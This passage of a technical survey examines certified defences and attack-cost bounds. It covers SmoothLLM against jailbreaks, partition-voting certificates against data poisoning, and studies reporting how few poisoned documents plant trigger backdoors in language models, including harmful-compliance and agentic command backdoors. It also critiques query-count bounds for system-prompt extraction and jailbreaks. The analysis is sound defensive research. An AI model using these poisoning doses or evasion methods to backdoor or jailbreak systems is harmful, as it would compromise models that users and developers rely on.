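SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the voting idea to the language model's answers. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each, and follows the majority, so the user gets a refusal if most of the answers are refusals. The method relies on the observation that automated attacks often produce a string of odd characters that stops working after a few characters change.

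Its guarantee turns this observation into an assumption. A jailbreak is "k-unstable" if it fails whenever at least k characters of its suffix change. Given k, the rest is a calculation. Suppose the suffix has 100 characters, SmoothLLM changes each with probability 10%, and 11 copies vote:

| Characters that must change (k) | Chance that the attack fails on one copy | Chance that the majority resists |
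|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.6% | above 99.99% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 63% |
| 15 | 7.3% | below 0.1% |

The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the protection comes from the value of k, which is a property of the attack. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for a prompt that survives more changes, and a request in plain sentences may still be readable with a tenth of its letters wrong. Chen and colleagues object that the assumption already implies robustness.

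They also certify character-level smoothing without any such assumption, using the knapsack bound on a detector. For Llama-3-8B, the average certified suffix is 5.26 characters, whereas the table shows near-certain protection against a 100-character suffix if k is 5. Most of the difference between the two guarantees comes from the assumption.

A 2025 revision of the guarantee drops the all-or-nothing condition and uses measured attack success in the bound. In a simplified version, suppose that an attack still works with probability at most e after at least k characters have changed. It then fails on one copy with probability at least (1 − e) times the figure in the table. With k = 5 and e = 20%, this is 78%, and the majority of 11 copies resists with probability at least 98%. This assumption is more realistic than a sharp cutoff because real attacks lose their effect gradually.

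The result still covers only attacks whose success falls at least as fast as the value of e in the formula requires, and the evidence for that value comes from existing attacks. If a new attack still works 60% of the time after five changes, the same formula guarantees only a 23% chance that the majority resists. Testing more prompts from the same attack makes the estimate of e more precise for that attack but does not limit how often a different attack can succeed. An operator can use such a bound to predict how the defence will perform against familiar attacks. It is a lower bound on attack cost only for attacks that satisfy the assumption, and an adaptive attacker will look for one that does not.

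## Counting poisoned training examples

Voting can also protect against poisoning if the voters are models trained on different data, rather than one network applied to noisy copies of an input. The attack cost is then the number of training examples an attacker must add, remove or change. Because this cost is a whole number, the two bounds can meet exactly. A certificate for 55 examples means every attack that uses 55 or fewer fails, so the cost is at least 56. If somebody finds a working attack that uses 56, the cost is exactly 56.

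### One vote per slice of the data

The simplest defence of this kind comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) works in three steps:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any example into a number, assigns each training example to one of k parts. The rule looks only at the example itself, so adding or removing other examples never moves it to another part.
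2. The operator trains one model on each part, with sorted data and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. All k models label the new input, and the most common label wins. In a tie, the label with the lower number in the list of classes wins.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and shrinks the lead by two. The certificate is therefore

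⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where n₁ is the winner's vote count, n₂ is the runner-up's, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 250 models cast 170 votes for one label, 60 for the runner-up, and 20 for various other labels. Switching 55 votes from the winner to the runner-up ties them at 115. If the winner also wins ties, the label survives until the 56th switch, so the certificate covers 55 examples. If the runner-up wins ties, the 55th switch changes the label, so the certificate covers only 54.

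Changing an existing example counts as two attacks, because it removes one example and adds another, and the two may fall in different parts. The same vote therefore protects against only 27 altered examples. Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. Its hash ignores the label, so a changed label affects only one part. Each model can also learn from all the images if it uses only the labels in its own part.

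The following table shows how many changes the two versions tolerate for at least half of the test images:

| Data set | Added or removed examples | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | over 500 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | over 300 |
| German traffic signs (43 classes) | 20 | 176 |

The certificate for MNIST requires a lead of more than 1,000 votes, and therefore more than 1,000 models. With 60,000 training images, each model is trained on fewer than 60 digits. That is enough to learn to recognise most digits, but 60 small photographs are too few to learn to tell cats from dogs. Splitting the training set into more parts allows a larger lead but leaves each model with less data, and on CIFAR-10 this trade-off limits the certificate to 9 of 50,000 images.

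### What an attacker would have to do

To overturn the vote of 170 to 60 with 56 examples, each example must land in a different part and switch that part's model from the winner to the runner-up. Spreading the examples out is easy in Levine and Feizi's experiments, where the hash is the sum of an image's pixel values. An attacker who knows the hash can put an image in a chosen part by slightly brightening a pixel.

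Changing a model's vote with a single example is harder. If the data set is MNIST, each of the 250 models has about 240 genuine digits to train on. A mislabelled near-copy of the target image might be enough to change the vote of a model that memorises its data, but not of one that averages over many examples. If each change takes three examples, the attack needs 168 poisoned examples, three times the lower bound. Moving votes to a third label is also less efficient, since each moved vote then narrows the lead by one instead of two.

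The certificate is tight over all models with the same vote counts. In principle, any single training example with a secret mark could control a model's prediction, and an attack on the vote would then need only 56 examples. For an actual network, the bound may be several times too low.

Two later methods count the votes more carefully. One is Finite Aggregation (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), which cuts the data into smaller pieces and trains each model on several of them, so several models share each piece. A poisoned example therefore reaches several models, but the hash determines which ones. Some of them may already vote against the winner, and the attacker can't choose to affect models that vote for it instead. The method raised the share of test images certified at a given number of poisoned examples by at most 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the data set.

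Run-Off Election, by Rezaei and colleagues (2023), adds a second round in which every model votes for one of the top two labels. In the example, if 15 of the 20 scattered votes went to the winner in this round, the result would be 185 to 65. The certificate would rise from 55 to about 60, unless the attacker could push a third label into the run-off with fewer poisoned examples. Applying the method to the two earlier ones gained up to 3 or 4 points. Both methods remove some waste in the counting but still assume that one example can control a model.

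### A certificate that an attack can match

The two bounds can be much closer together when a classifier involves no training. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) studies few-shot classification, in which a user has a few labelled examples per class and a large pretrained model that turns any image into a list of numbers, called its features. For each class, FCert measures the distance from the new image's features to those of each labelled example, discards the K′ largest and K′ smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

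Suppose each class has five examples and K′ = 2, so that only the middle distance counts. The distances to the "dog" examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and those to the "cat" examples are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Dog wins by 3 to 7. Now let the attacker replace examples in both classes:

- With one replacement per class, the best the attacker can do is turn the 1 into something large and the 9 into something small. The middle distances become 4 and 6, and dog still wins.
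- With two per class, the dog distances become 3, 4, 5 and two large numbers, and the cat distances become two small numbers, 5, 6 and 7. Both middle distances are 5, which is a tie.

The certificate is T* = 1 replacement per class. Wang and colleagues prove that an attack of size T* + 1 always exists such that FCert no longer predicts the original label "or there exist ties". The example shows why they need the last clause, because if dog wins ties, two replacements per class fail and the attack needs three. If the nearest cat example were at 4.9 instead of 5, two would be enough.

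This tightness is stronger than DPA's because the attack works against the actual classifier, not a hypothetical one with the same votes. The attack in the proof raises the distances in the winning class by replacing some examples with copies of the most distant one. However, the threat model is generous to the attacker, who knows every clean example, the algorithm, its settings, the pretrained model's parameters and the image to be misclassified, and may substitute any input with any label. An attacker who had to guess the test image, or get the replacements past a person who looks at all five pictures, might need more replacements or fail altogether. FCert also takes the pretrained model as given, so it doesn't protect against poisoning of the data used to train that model.

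### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

No such matching attack is known for networks that learn from thousands of examples. In 2022 Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a general rule for that case, the Lethal Dose Conjecture. They conjectured that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a certain prediction right, then about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N are enough to spoil that prediction, whatever learner the defender uses.

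One half of the rule follows from partition voting. If the data is split into N/n parts of n examples each, most of the models trained on those parts predict correctly, so the lead is a fixed fraction of N/n, and so is the certificate. The other half is the conjecture that no defence can do better than this by more than a constant factor. Wang, Levine and Feizi proved it for a few stylised learning problems, including one in which the learner must memorise isolated facts, and left the general claim open.

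A memorising problem illustrates both the argument and the constant. Suppose one training example in 1,000 gives the answer to a certain question, and nothing else in the data hints at it. A learner needs about n = 2,300 examples for a 90% chance of seeing the answer at least once. A training set of N = 100,000 examples contains about 100 copies of the answer, and N/n is about 43.

- Upper bound: an attacker adds about 100 copies of a wrong answer. True and false copies are now equally common, and no learner has grounds to prefer the true ones.
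- Lower bound: a vote of 43 models gives about 39 that have seen the answer and 4 that have not. Even if those 4 agree on the same wrong answer, the lead is 35, which certifies 17 added examples. The cost is at least 18.

The attack therefore takes between 18 and about 100 poisoned examples, a gap ratio of 5.6, and the conjecture's N/n of 43 lies within that range. N/n also depends on what "needs" means. If a 60% chance of seeing the answer is enough, n falls to about 920 and N/n rises to 109, although neither the data nor the attack has changed. The conjecture describes how the number of poisoned examples scales, and N/n may be off from the actual number by a factor of several in either direction.

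It is more useful as a guide to building defences, because it implies that a learner that needs half as many clean examples can tolerate about twice as many poisoned ones. Wang, Levine and Feizi found roughly this on CIFAR-10, where they doubled DPA's certified robustness just by using better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

### The 250 documents

If n stays fixed, the conjectured dose grows in proportion to the training set. Researchers who poisoned language models long assumed something similar and expressed the dose as a percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption with the largest such experiments up to then.

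They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Here, the model should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

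With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size. Its effect was measured by the rise in perplexity after the trigger, where higher perplexity means less predictable text. A rise of 50 means noticeably broken text, and the poisoned models ended training with rises of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of that of the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about equally well in both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller in the larger model. It did not work with 100 documents.

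Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. The team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. In the Llama experiments, they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

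The 250 is an upper bound on the number of poisoned documents an attack needs, while the failure with 100 is evidence about only one recipe. Souly and colleagues tried no dose between 100 and 250, so even for that recipe the threshold could be 110 or 240. An attacker could also write the documents differently, choose another trigger or settle for a less complete effect. The arrangement of the examples matters too, since in their experiments the German backdoor needed more examples when many of them fell in the same training batch. Nobody has proved that every set of 100 documents would fail. For ordinary training, the only proved lower bound is 1, since a model trained without poison does not have the backdoor, so the gap ratio is 250.

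A partition vote could give a better lower bound, but the bound would apply only if the operator replaced the 13-billion-parameter model with at least 500 much smaller ones. Certifying a prediction against 250 added documents requires a lead of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. If we divide the 260 billion tokens among 500 models, each gets 520 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the original.

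The constant dose does not refute the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which concerns the best possible defence, because Souly and colleagues trained without any defence. The conjecture also concerns predictions that a model can learn from the clean data. In the memorising problem, a larger training set contains more copies of the true answer, so the attacker needs more poisoned examples to outnumber them. Ordinary web text doesn't contain the trigger, so more of it adds little direct evidence against the backdoor.

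For deployed chatbots, 250 documents may not be an upper bound. After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack that survives a realistic version of this stage, and the pretraining backdoors did not survive their small-scale test of it. More training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is a simple target and that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

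### Doses reported in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, fill part of that gap. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then ran a clean version of the later stages, and tested whether the finished agent, a model that issues commands on a computer, would issue the attacker's command. All their models saw the same 100 billion tokens. With 0.1% of them poisoned, which is 100 million tokens, the attack succeeded on the following shares of test prompts:

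| Parameters | One type of trigger | Another type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts works. A rate of 92.7% is therefore compatible with a success rate of only about 8% per attempt. The measure suits an attacker who can try many times, but it may overstate how reliably the backdoor works on a single try.

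The 4-billion-parameter model still showed some success when Hu and colleagues reduced the dose to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment the backdoor survived the later training. But the runs at the lower doses used only one seed each, and "some success" is much weaker than a backdoor that works reliably. Results for the two triggers also differ by a factor of almost nine at the same dose and model size, so a dose is hard to interpret without knowing which behaviour and trigger it was measured for.

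It is unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues found that they are. So did *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studied fine-tuning with adapters, small sets of added weights. A 7-billion-parameter model learned a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, in tests with 3 to 50 poisoned examples and one to three seeds per dose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite. It used poison that makes a model prefer one named entity over another, without any trigger. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. These models are much smaller than Hu and colleagues' largest, and instruction training may remove a general preference more easily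 than a response to a rare trigger, but no experiment has yet varied these factors separately.

### A certificate for backdoors

Certificates against backdoors exist for small image classifiers. They are harder to prove than DPA's because the attacker also alters the test input, by adding the trigger. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes the attacker by four limits: the number of altered training examples, the size of the change to each, whether labels may change, and the size of the change to the test input. The attacker may alter training examples but not add or remove any.

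The defence draws a random bag of k training examples, adds noise to them and to the test input, trains a model on the bag and records its vote. It repeats this 10,000 times for MNIST and 1,000 times for CIFAR-10. Without noise, the certificate resembles DPA's. If the attacker alters m of n examples, the chance that a bag contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

In the worst case, every bag that contains an altered image switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the label is safe if the winner's lead exceeds twice the chance that a bag contains an altered image. With 60,000 images of digits, bags of 100 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the certificate covers 357 altered images.

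Noise helps when each alteration is small, because a noisy altered image then looks much like a noisy original. Rose and Oprea use an f-divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to bound how much the attack can shift the distribution of noisy bags. With an alteration of ℓ2 size 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, one altered image in a bag can change the probability of any vote by at most 68 percentage points instead of 100. If the vote remained 95% to 5%, the certificate would rise from 357 images to about 540. At size 2 the limit is 95 points, so noise barely raises the certificate. In Rose and Oprea's MNIST experiments, the certificate at size 2 likewise nearly matched the one for unlimited alterations. Noise also makes the models less accurate, which narrows the lead in the vote.

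They compared their method's defence against backdoors with that of RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set without drawing bags. On the task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, RAB certified nothing useful once the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training images. The new method still certified over 45% of test images when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images, or about 260. This is a large gain over RAB but a modest guarantee, because a classifier that always answers "1" would be right on about half the test images however many training images the attacker altered.

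Rose and Oprea also explain that their bound can lose precision because their analysis replaces the set of distributions the attacker can produce with a larger set that is easier to describe. The replacement loses no precision if they can exactly compute one family of f-divergences, the hockey-stick divergences. In that case, the certificate is the best that anyone can prove from the vote shares alone.

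The other loss comes from comparing the bags one by one. The proof pairs each bag before the attack with the same bag after it and adds up the differences, as if an observer knew which examples had gone into each bag. Suppose a training set has two examples and the attacker swaps them. Bags of one example have the same distribution as before, but the pairwise comparison counts every bag as changed. Rose and Oprea prove that this loss equals the extra divergence from knowing which examples are in the bag. If there is no noise and all the examples are distinct, the loss is zero, because the bag's contents show which examples are in it. With noise, the loss generally remains. Their method exactly reproduces the certificates of BagFlip, an earlier defence with bags and random flips. This analysis suggests that BagFlip's classifiers are more robust than either proof shows, since the voting models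 are trained without a record of which examples went into their bags.

Rose and Oprea do not give a figure for the loss in their own experiments. They say the next step towards stronger certificates is to use facts about the actual learner and data set.

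## Lower bounds on the number of queries

Certificates limit how small a successful attack can be, but they do not set a minimum on the effort needed to find one. For an attacker with black-box access, part of that effort is querying the model. If a provider knew the least number of queries an attacker needs, it could set its usage limits below that number. Nelson and colleagues proved such a minimum for convex detectors in the worst case. Researchers have since looked for a minimum that applies to trained classifiers and language models.

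### An attacker who does not know the training set

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale, because an attacker with unlimited queries eventually learns how the classifier labels every input. They define query complexity as the fewest queries an attacker needs to cause, with 99% probability, at least half the errors a white-box attacker could cause with changes of the same size.

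This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set or any random choices made during training. An attacker who also knew the training set and the random choices could train an identical classifier and would need no queries. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a change for every possible input.

A counting argument gives the lower bound:

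1. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and the attacker can choose between at most 2^q plans.
2. Different training sets produce different classifiers. Suppose that any single plan works against at most a share s of them.
3. All the plans together then work against at most a share 2^q · s.
4. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs 2^q · s ≥ 1 − κ, and therefore q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

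If no single plan works against more than a fraction s = 10⁻⁶ of classifiers, an attacker who wants 99% reliability needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe s as a measure of the entropy, or unpredictability, of the decision boundary. The value of s is smaller when the boundary varies more from one training set to another. But the bound grows with the logarithm of 1/s, so it reaches 1,000 queries only when s is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

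### Classifiers with unpredictable boundaries

Głuch and Urbanke prove that a very simple classifier, the nearest-neighbour rule, reaches such values. It gives each input the label of the closest training example. The two classes in their task are parallel line segments of length m, with 2m training points scattered over them at random. The rule makes errors where one segment has a long gap between training points, because the closest point may then be on the other segment. An attacker that finds one gap learns almost nothing about distant gaps, so it has to explore a fixed share of the segments. The number of queries therefore grows at least in proportion to m. The theorem requires the attacker to achieve a certain fixed fraction of the white-box damage, which need not be one half.

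A straight-line classifier on the same task is much easier to attack. Two binary searches find two points on the dividing line, which determine the rest of it, however many training examples there were. If the line runs midway between the segments, small changes cause no errors, so the query complexity is zero. A low query complexity can therefore mean either that a classifier is easy to attack or that it has no errors to find.

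The lower bound for neural networks is partly conjecture. Głuch and Urbanke consider networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, trained to tell apart two concentric spheres in d dimensions. The learned boundary is an ellipsoid. They prove that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to d in a simplified case, where the errors form a single randomly placed cap on one of the spheres, and conjecture that the real networks are at least as hard to attack. They also expect an attack with about d² queries to work, since it takes about that many numbers to describe an ellipsoid. For d = 500, the two estimates are 500 and 250,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

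A more general theorem relates the number of queries to the classifier's accuracy. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and η the error rate a white-box attacker can cause. If every input within the attacker's reach has at most a C · δ chance of being mislabeled, over the random choice of training set, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. Halving δ therefore raises this bound by only one query. With η = 50% and C = 1, the attacker needs at least 5 queries for a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs and 18 for one that errs on one in a million.

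### The perfect adversary

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) defines a stricter task for the attacker. Given n inputs, a perfect adversary must find an adversarial example for every input that has one, and must be able to do so for any classifier in a given family.

The number of queries depends heavily on the threat model. Suppose a classifier divides a plane with a straight line. If the attacker may move a point by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1, the permitted region is a diamond, and five queries are enough to tell whether an attack can succeed, one for the point itself and one for each corner, by the same convexity argument that Nelson and colleagues used. If the limit is an ℓ2 distance of 1, the region is a disc, and no fixed number of queries is enough, since the line might cut off an arbitrarily thin sliver. A fixed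 number is enough if slightly larger changes are allowed. With a tolerance of 1%, the attacker can query the 23 corners of a regular polygon that fits between circles of radius 1 and 1.01. If all the corners have the same label as the point, no change smaller than 1 succeeds.

Ashtiani and colleagues' main theorem connects such an adversary to learning. Suppose a perfect adversary needs a number of queries proportional to n and only queries points within the permitted changes. A learner can then add the queried points to its training data, and fitting them correctly guarantees robustness on the original examples. If the family of classifiers also meets a further technical condition and contains a perfectly robust classifier, learning a robust classifier takes not many more examples than learning an ordinary one. So if robust learning for such a family takes far more examples, no adversary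 of this kind exists.

The converse gives a lower bound on the number of queries only for attackers who must never miss an adversarial example. It doesn't rule out an attacker who finds 99% of them, or one who never misses but needs n² queries.

### Why these results give no number for a deployed model

Both results concern families of classifiers, whereas a deployed model is a single fixed function. Some attack on that function may work on the first try, without any queries. The minimum number of queries is therefore above zero only if the attacker is uncertain about the model and must succeed reliably against every model it could be.

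Computing Głuch and Urbanke's bound for a commercial image classifier requires knowing s, how well the best possible plan works across all the models the same training process could have produced. Nobody can search all plans, and testing only some gives a lower bound on s, which makes the query bound too high. Attacks are also known to transfer from one network to another, and if a single plan worked against half of the possible models, the bound would be one query.

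A language model also returns more than a yes or no. If each reply can take A forms, q queries allow A^q plans, and the bound must be divided by log₂ A. A 100-word reply can take so many forms that this bound would be close to zero unless s were extraordinarily small. A useful bound for language models would therefore have to account for how much of each reply helps the attacker.

### A claimed minimum from leaked bits

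Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure that amount with mutual information, which is the average number of bits that an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. The unknown T is what the attacker wants to learn, such as a hidden instruction or whether an attack succeeds. The observation Z is what the service returns, which may include the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to words. If each query reveals at most I bits about T, the paper's main theorem states that an attacker who accepts an error probability of ε needs at least

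log₂(1/ε)/I

queries. (Here ε is a probability, not the size of a change.) Kaneko and Baldwin also describe an attack that they argue needs no more than this many queries on average, apart from an additive constant, and conclude that the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

Such a formula would let a provider calculate a limit on queries from what it discloses. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, MBZUAI, presents it that way. *Spore* (2026), which studies the extraction of private data from language models, uses the same formula to compare attacks.

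### Checking the proof

The theorem fails when T is the result of a fair coin toss and the model reveals it correctly in response to every query. One query reveals the whole secret, so I = 1 and the attacker then makes no errors. But at ε = 0.001, log₂(1/ε) is 9.97, so the formula requires ten queries. A provider that relied on the formula and allowed only nine queries would not prevent the attack.

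The proof begins with Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how accurately anyone can guess an unknown from partial information. For a fair coin toss, it gives

N · I ≥ 1 − h(ε),

where N is the number of queries and h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). At ε = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 0.99, so the minimum is one query, as it should be. Kaneko and Baldwin next replace the entropy term h(ε) with the larger quantity log₂(1/ε). This gives only N · I ≥ 1 − log₂(1/ε), which is negative here and rules nothing out. The paper instead concludes that N · I ≥ log₂(1/ε), which does not follow. It would require the attacker to collect ten bits about a secret that contains one.

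The formula also fails when the answers are noisy. Suppose each answer is wrong 11% of the time, independently of the others, so that I is 0.5. An attacker who asks 11 times and goes with the majority is wrong in 0.05% of cases, while 9 or 10 questions leave an error of 0.14%. The two cases compare as follows at ε = 0.001:

| | Answers always correct | Answers wrong 11% of the time |
|---|---|---|
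| Bits per query | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum by the claimed formula | 10 | 20 |
| Minimum by Fano's inequality | 1 | 2 |
| Queries actually needed | 1 | 11 |

Fano's inequality gives a correct lower bound in both columns, but the bound is loose in the second. With noisy answers, the number of queries grows with log(1/ε), as the paper claims, but the paper's formula overstates the minimum. With perfect answers, the number of queries does not grow with log(1/ε), so the formula is wrong by more than a constant factor.

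The attack that supposedly matches the lower bound also shows the problem. It is a sequential test, which collects answers until the evidence for one value of T is strong enough. In the noisy example, the attacker stops when one answer leads by four, which takes about five queries on average, a quarter of the claimed minimum. The test is sound, but its speed depends on the expected log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an answer favours the true value over the false one on average. In the example this ratio is 2.35 bits, while the mutual information is 0.5 bits. The two bounds appear to match partly because the paper uses I for both quantities, the expected ratio in the appendix and the mutual information in the lower bound.

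Another problem with applying the proof to jailbreaks is that it bounds the probability that the attacker guesses T wrongly, where T records whether an attack succeeds. An attacker who correctly predicts that a prompt will fail has not jailbroken the model. An attacker can also send a working prompt on the first attempt without being able to predict the result.

The version Kaneko and Baldwin published at NeurIPS 2025 contains the same theorem and proof. No correction or reply seems to have appeared by October 2026.

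### Secrets with many possible values

The paper also gives a bound for a secret with K equally likely values, and that one holds:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I.

For example, suppose a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to a model) contains a random 100-bit key, so K = 2¹⁰⁰. If each query reveals 1.5 bits and the attacker accepts a 1% chance of error, the bound is (99 − 1)/1.5 ≈ 65.3, so the attack needs at least 66 queries. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) uses a simpler version for complete recovery. It divides the entropy of the secret by the bits leaked per query, which gives 67 queries for the same key.

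Kaneko and Baldwin assume that, for a given secret, the answers are independent and follow the same distribution. The bound requires only that N answers reveal at most N · I bits in total, which is true under this assumption even if some answers repeat information. An attacker who changes the question after each answer violates the assumption, so a provider facing such an attacker would need a limit on I that holds for every possible question.

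The lower bound of 66 queries depends on no answer revealing more than 1.5 bits, which is hard to guarantee. If some prompt makes the model print the 100-bit key in full, the minimum falls to one query.

The paper derives log₂(1/ε)/I from this bound as well, provided that (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 is at least log₂(1/ε). The derivation is valid for large K, but it makes the bound much weaker, reducing the minimum for the 100-bit key from 66 queries to 5. At ε = 0.001, the condition requires at least about 2,000 possible values. It never holds for K = 2, where the left-hand side is −ε. The formula can therefore be justified for extracting a long hidden text, but not for a yes-or-no property such as jailbreak success.

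### What the experiment shows

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their formula on seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, to jailbreak models, and to recover articles that the researchers had made a model "unlearn". The adaptive attacks used the model's replies to improve the next prompt. In one, a second language model rewrote the request after each refusal. The non-adaptive attack tried paraphrases. Every attack stopped after 2,000 queries.

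Attackers who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand queries. Adding word probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage I, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97 for the adaptive attacks. They were between −0.32 and 0.26 for the non-adaptive attacks, as one would expect from an attacker who doesn't use the extra information.

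The paper states that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1, but its table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. This is weak evidence against the claim, because about twenty tests are likely to produce one such value by chance. The 0.978 for the smallest OLMo model is stranger, because the table describes it as the lowest p-value from three tasks. If the tests were independent and the true slopes were −1, the lowest of three would be that high only about once in 90,000 times, so the column's description may be wrong.

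The slopes do not validate the theorem, because they show only how the number of queries varies with I. The error in the proof concerns log₂(1/ε), which sets the height of the line. For example, N = 10/I and N = 1/I both have a slope of −1 on a log-log plot, but they differ tenfold in the number of queries. None of the adaptive attacks tried needed fewer queries than the formula allows, but other attacks might.

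The plotted minimum also depends on an estimate of the leakage, I. Kaneko and Baldwin used three methods that approximate I from below and took the highest result. They call this conservative, but I is in the denominator, so an underestimate makes the minimum too high. If the true leakage is 1 bit and the estimate is 0.5, the computed minimum is twice the true one. As with CLEVER, a provider that treated the estimate as a guarantee would overstate its security.

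Part of the inverse relation may also come from how the paper defines leakage. The success label is computed from the reply, so a visible reply may reveal it completely, and I is then the entropy of the success rate. Suppose two attacks succeed at random, one after 1,000 queries on average and the other after 30. Their values of I are 0.011 and 0.21. A line between these points has a slope of −1.2, although neither attacker learned anything useful from the failures. This could produce some of the inverse relation, but not a slope of exactly −1.

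The measurements are still useful to a provider that is deciding what to disclose. Across seven models, the adaptive attacks needed far fewer queries when they could use word probabilities or visible reasoning. Making the models' outputs less random reduced the estimated leakage and raised the number of queries. Kaneko and Baldwin call that increase exponential, but a slope of −1 means that halving the leakage only doubles the number of queries. Their results support comparisons between settings for the attacks they ran, but the query counts are only upper bounds on the number an attack needs.

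## Controlled tests of which bound is loose

Attack distances and query counts may be far above the true minimum, and a failed attack alone does not show whether an adversarial example exists. An exact solver can determine whether one exists for a small network. For larger networks, researchers can test the attack on a problem whose answer they already know.

### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, describes such a test. The tester alters the defended classifier so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then reruns the defense designer's attack. If the attack misses one of these examples, its failure on the original model is not evidence of robustness.

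Most image classifiers have many layers that turn an image into features, followed by one linear layer that turns the features into label scores. The test keeps the feature layers and replaces the last one. For each test image and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the tester does the following:

1. Draw 999 altered copies of the image at random, in which no pixel changes by more than 0.95ε.
2. Draw one more copy in which every pixel moves by exactly ε. This is the planted example.
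3. Run the image and all the copies through the feature layers.
4. Train a new linear layer that gives the planted example one label and everything else the other. If no linear layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
5. Move the new decision boundary almost up to the planted example, so that few other changes within the budget flip the label. Rescale the scores to the original model's range, because unusually large or small scores can make a weak attack fail.
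6. Run the attack from the unaltered image. It succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that has the planted example's label.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 images from CIFAR-10 and set the pass mark at 0.95. They also tried 400 random changes per image, because a test that random changes can pass is a poor measure of an attack.

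On the toy network with margin 1 − |x|, an attack that has a budget of 1.2 and tries multiples of 0.8 can only try 0.8. It finds nothing, although every x above 1 flips the label. To test this attack, we can plant an adversarial example at 1.2 by giving the network a last layer that changes the label once relu(x) exceeds 1.19. The attack tries 0.8 again and misses the planted example. An attack in steps of 0.1 finds the planted example at 1.2 and, on the original network, the natural one at 1.1.

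### Reading a fail and a pass

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The other two had no known break, so the test gave new information about them.

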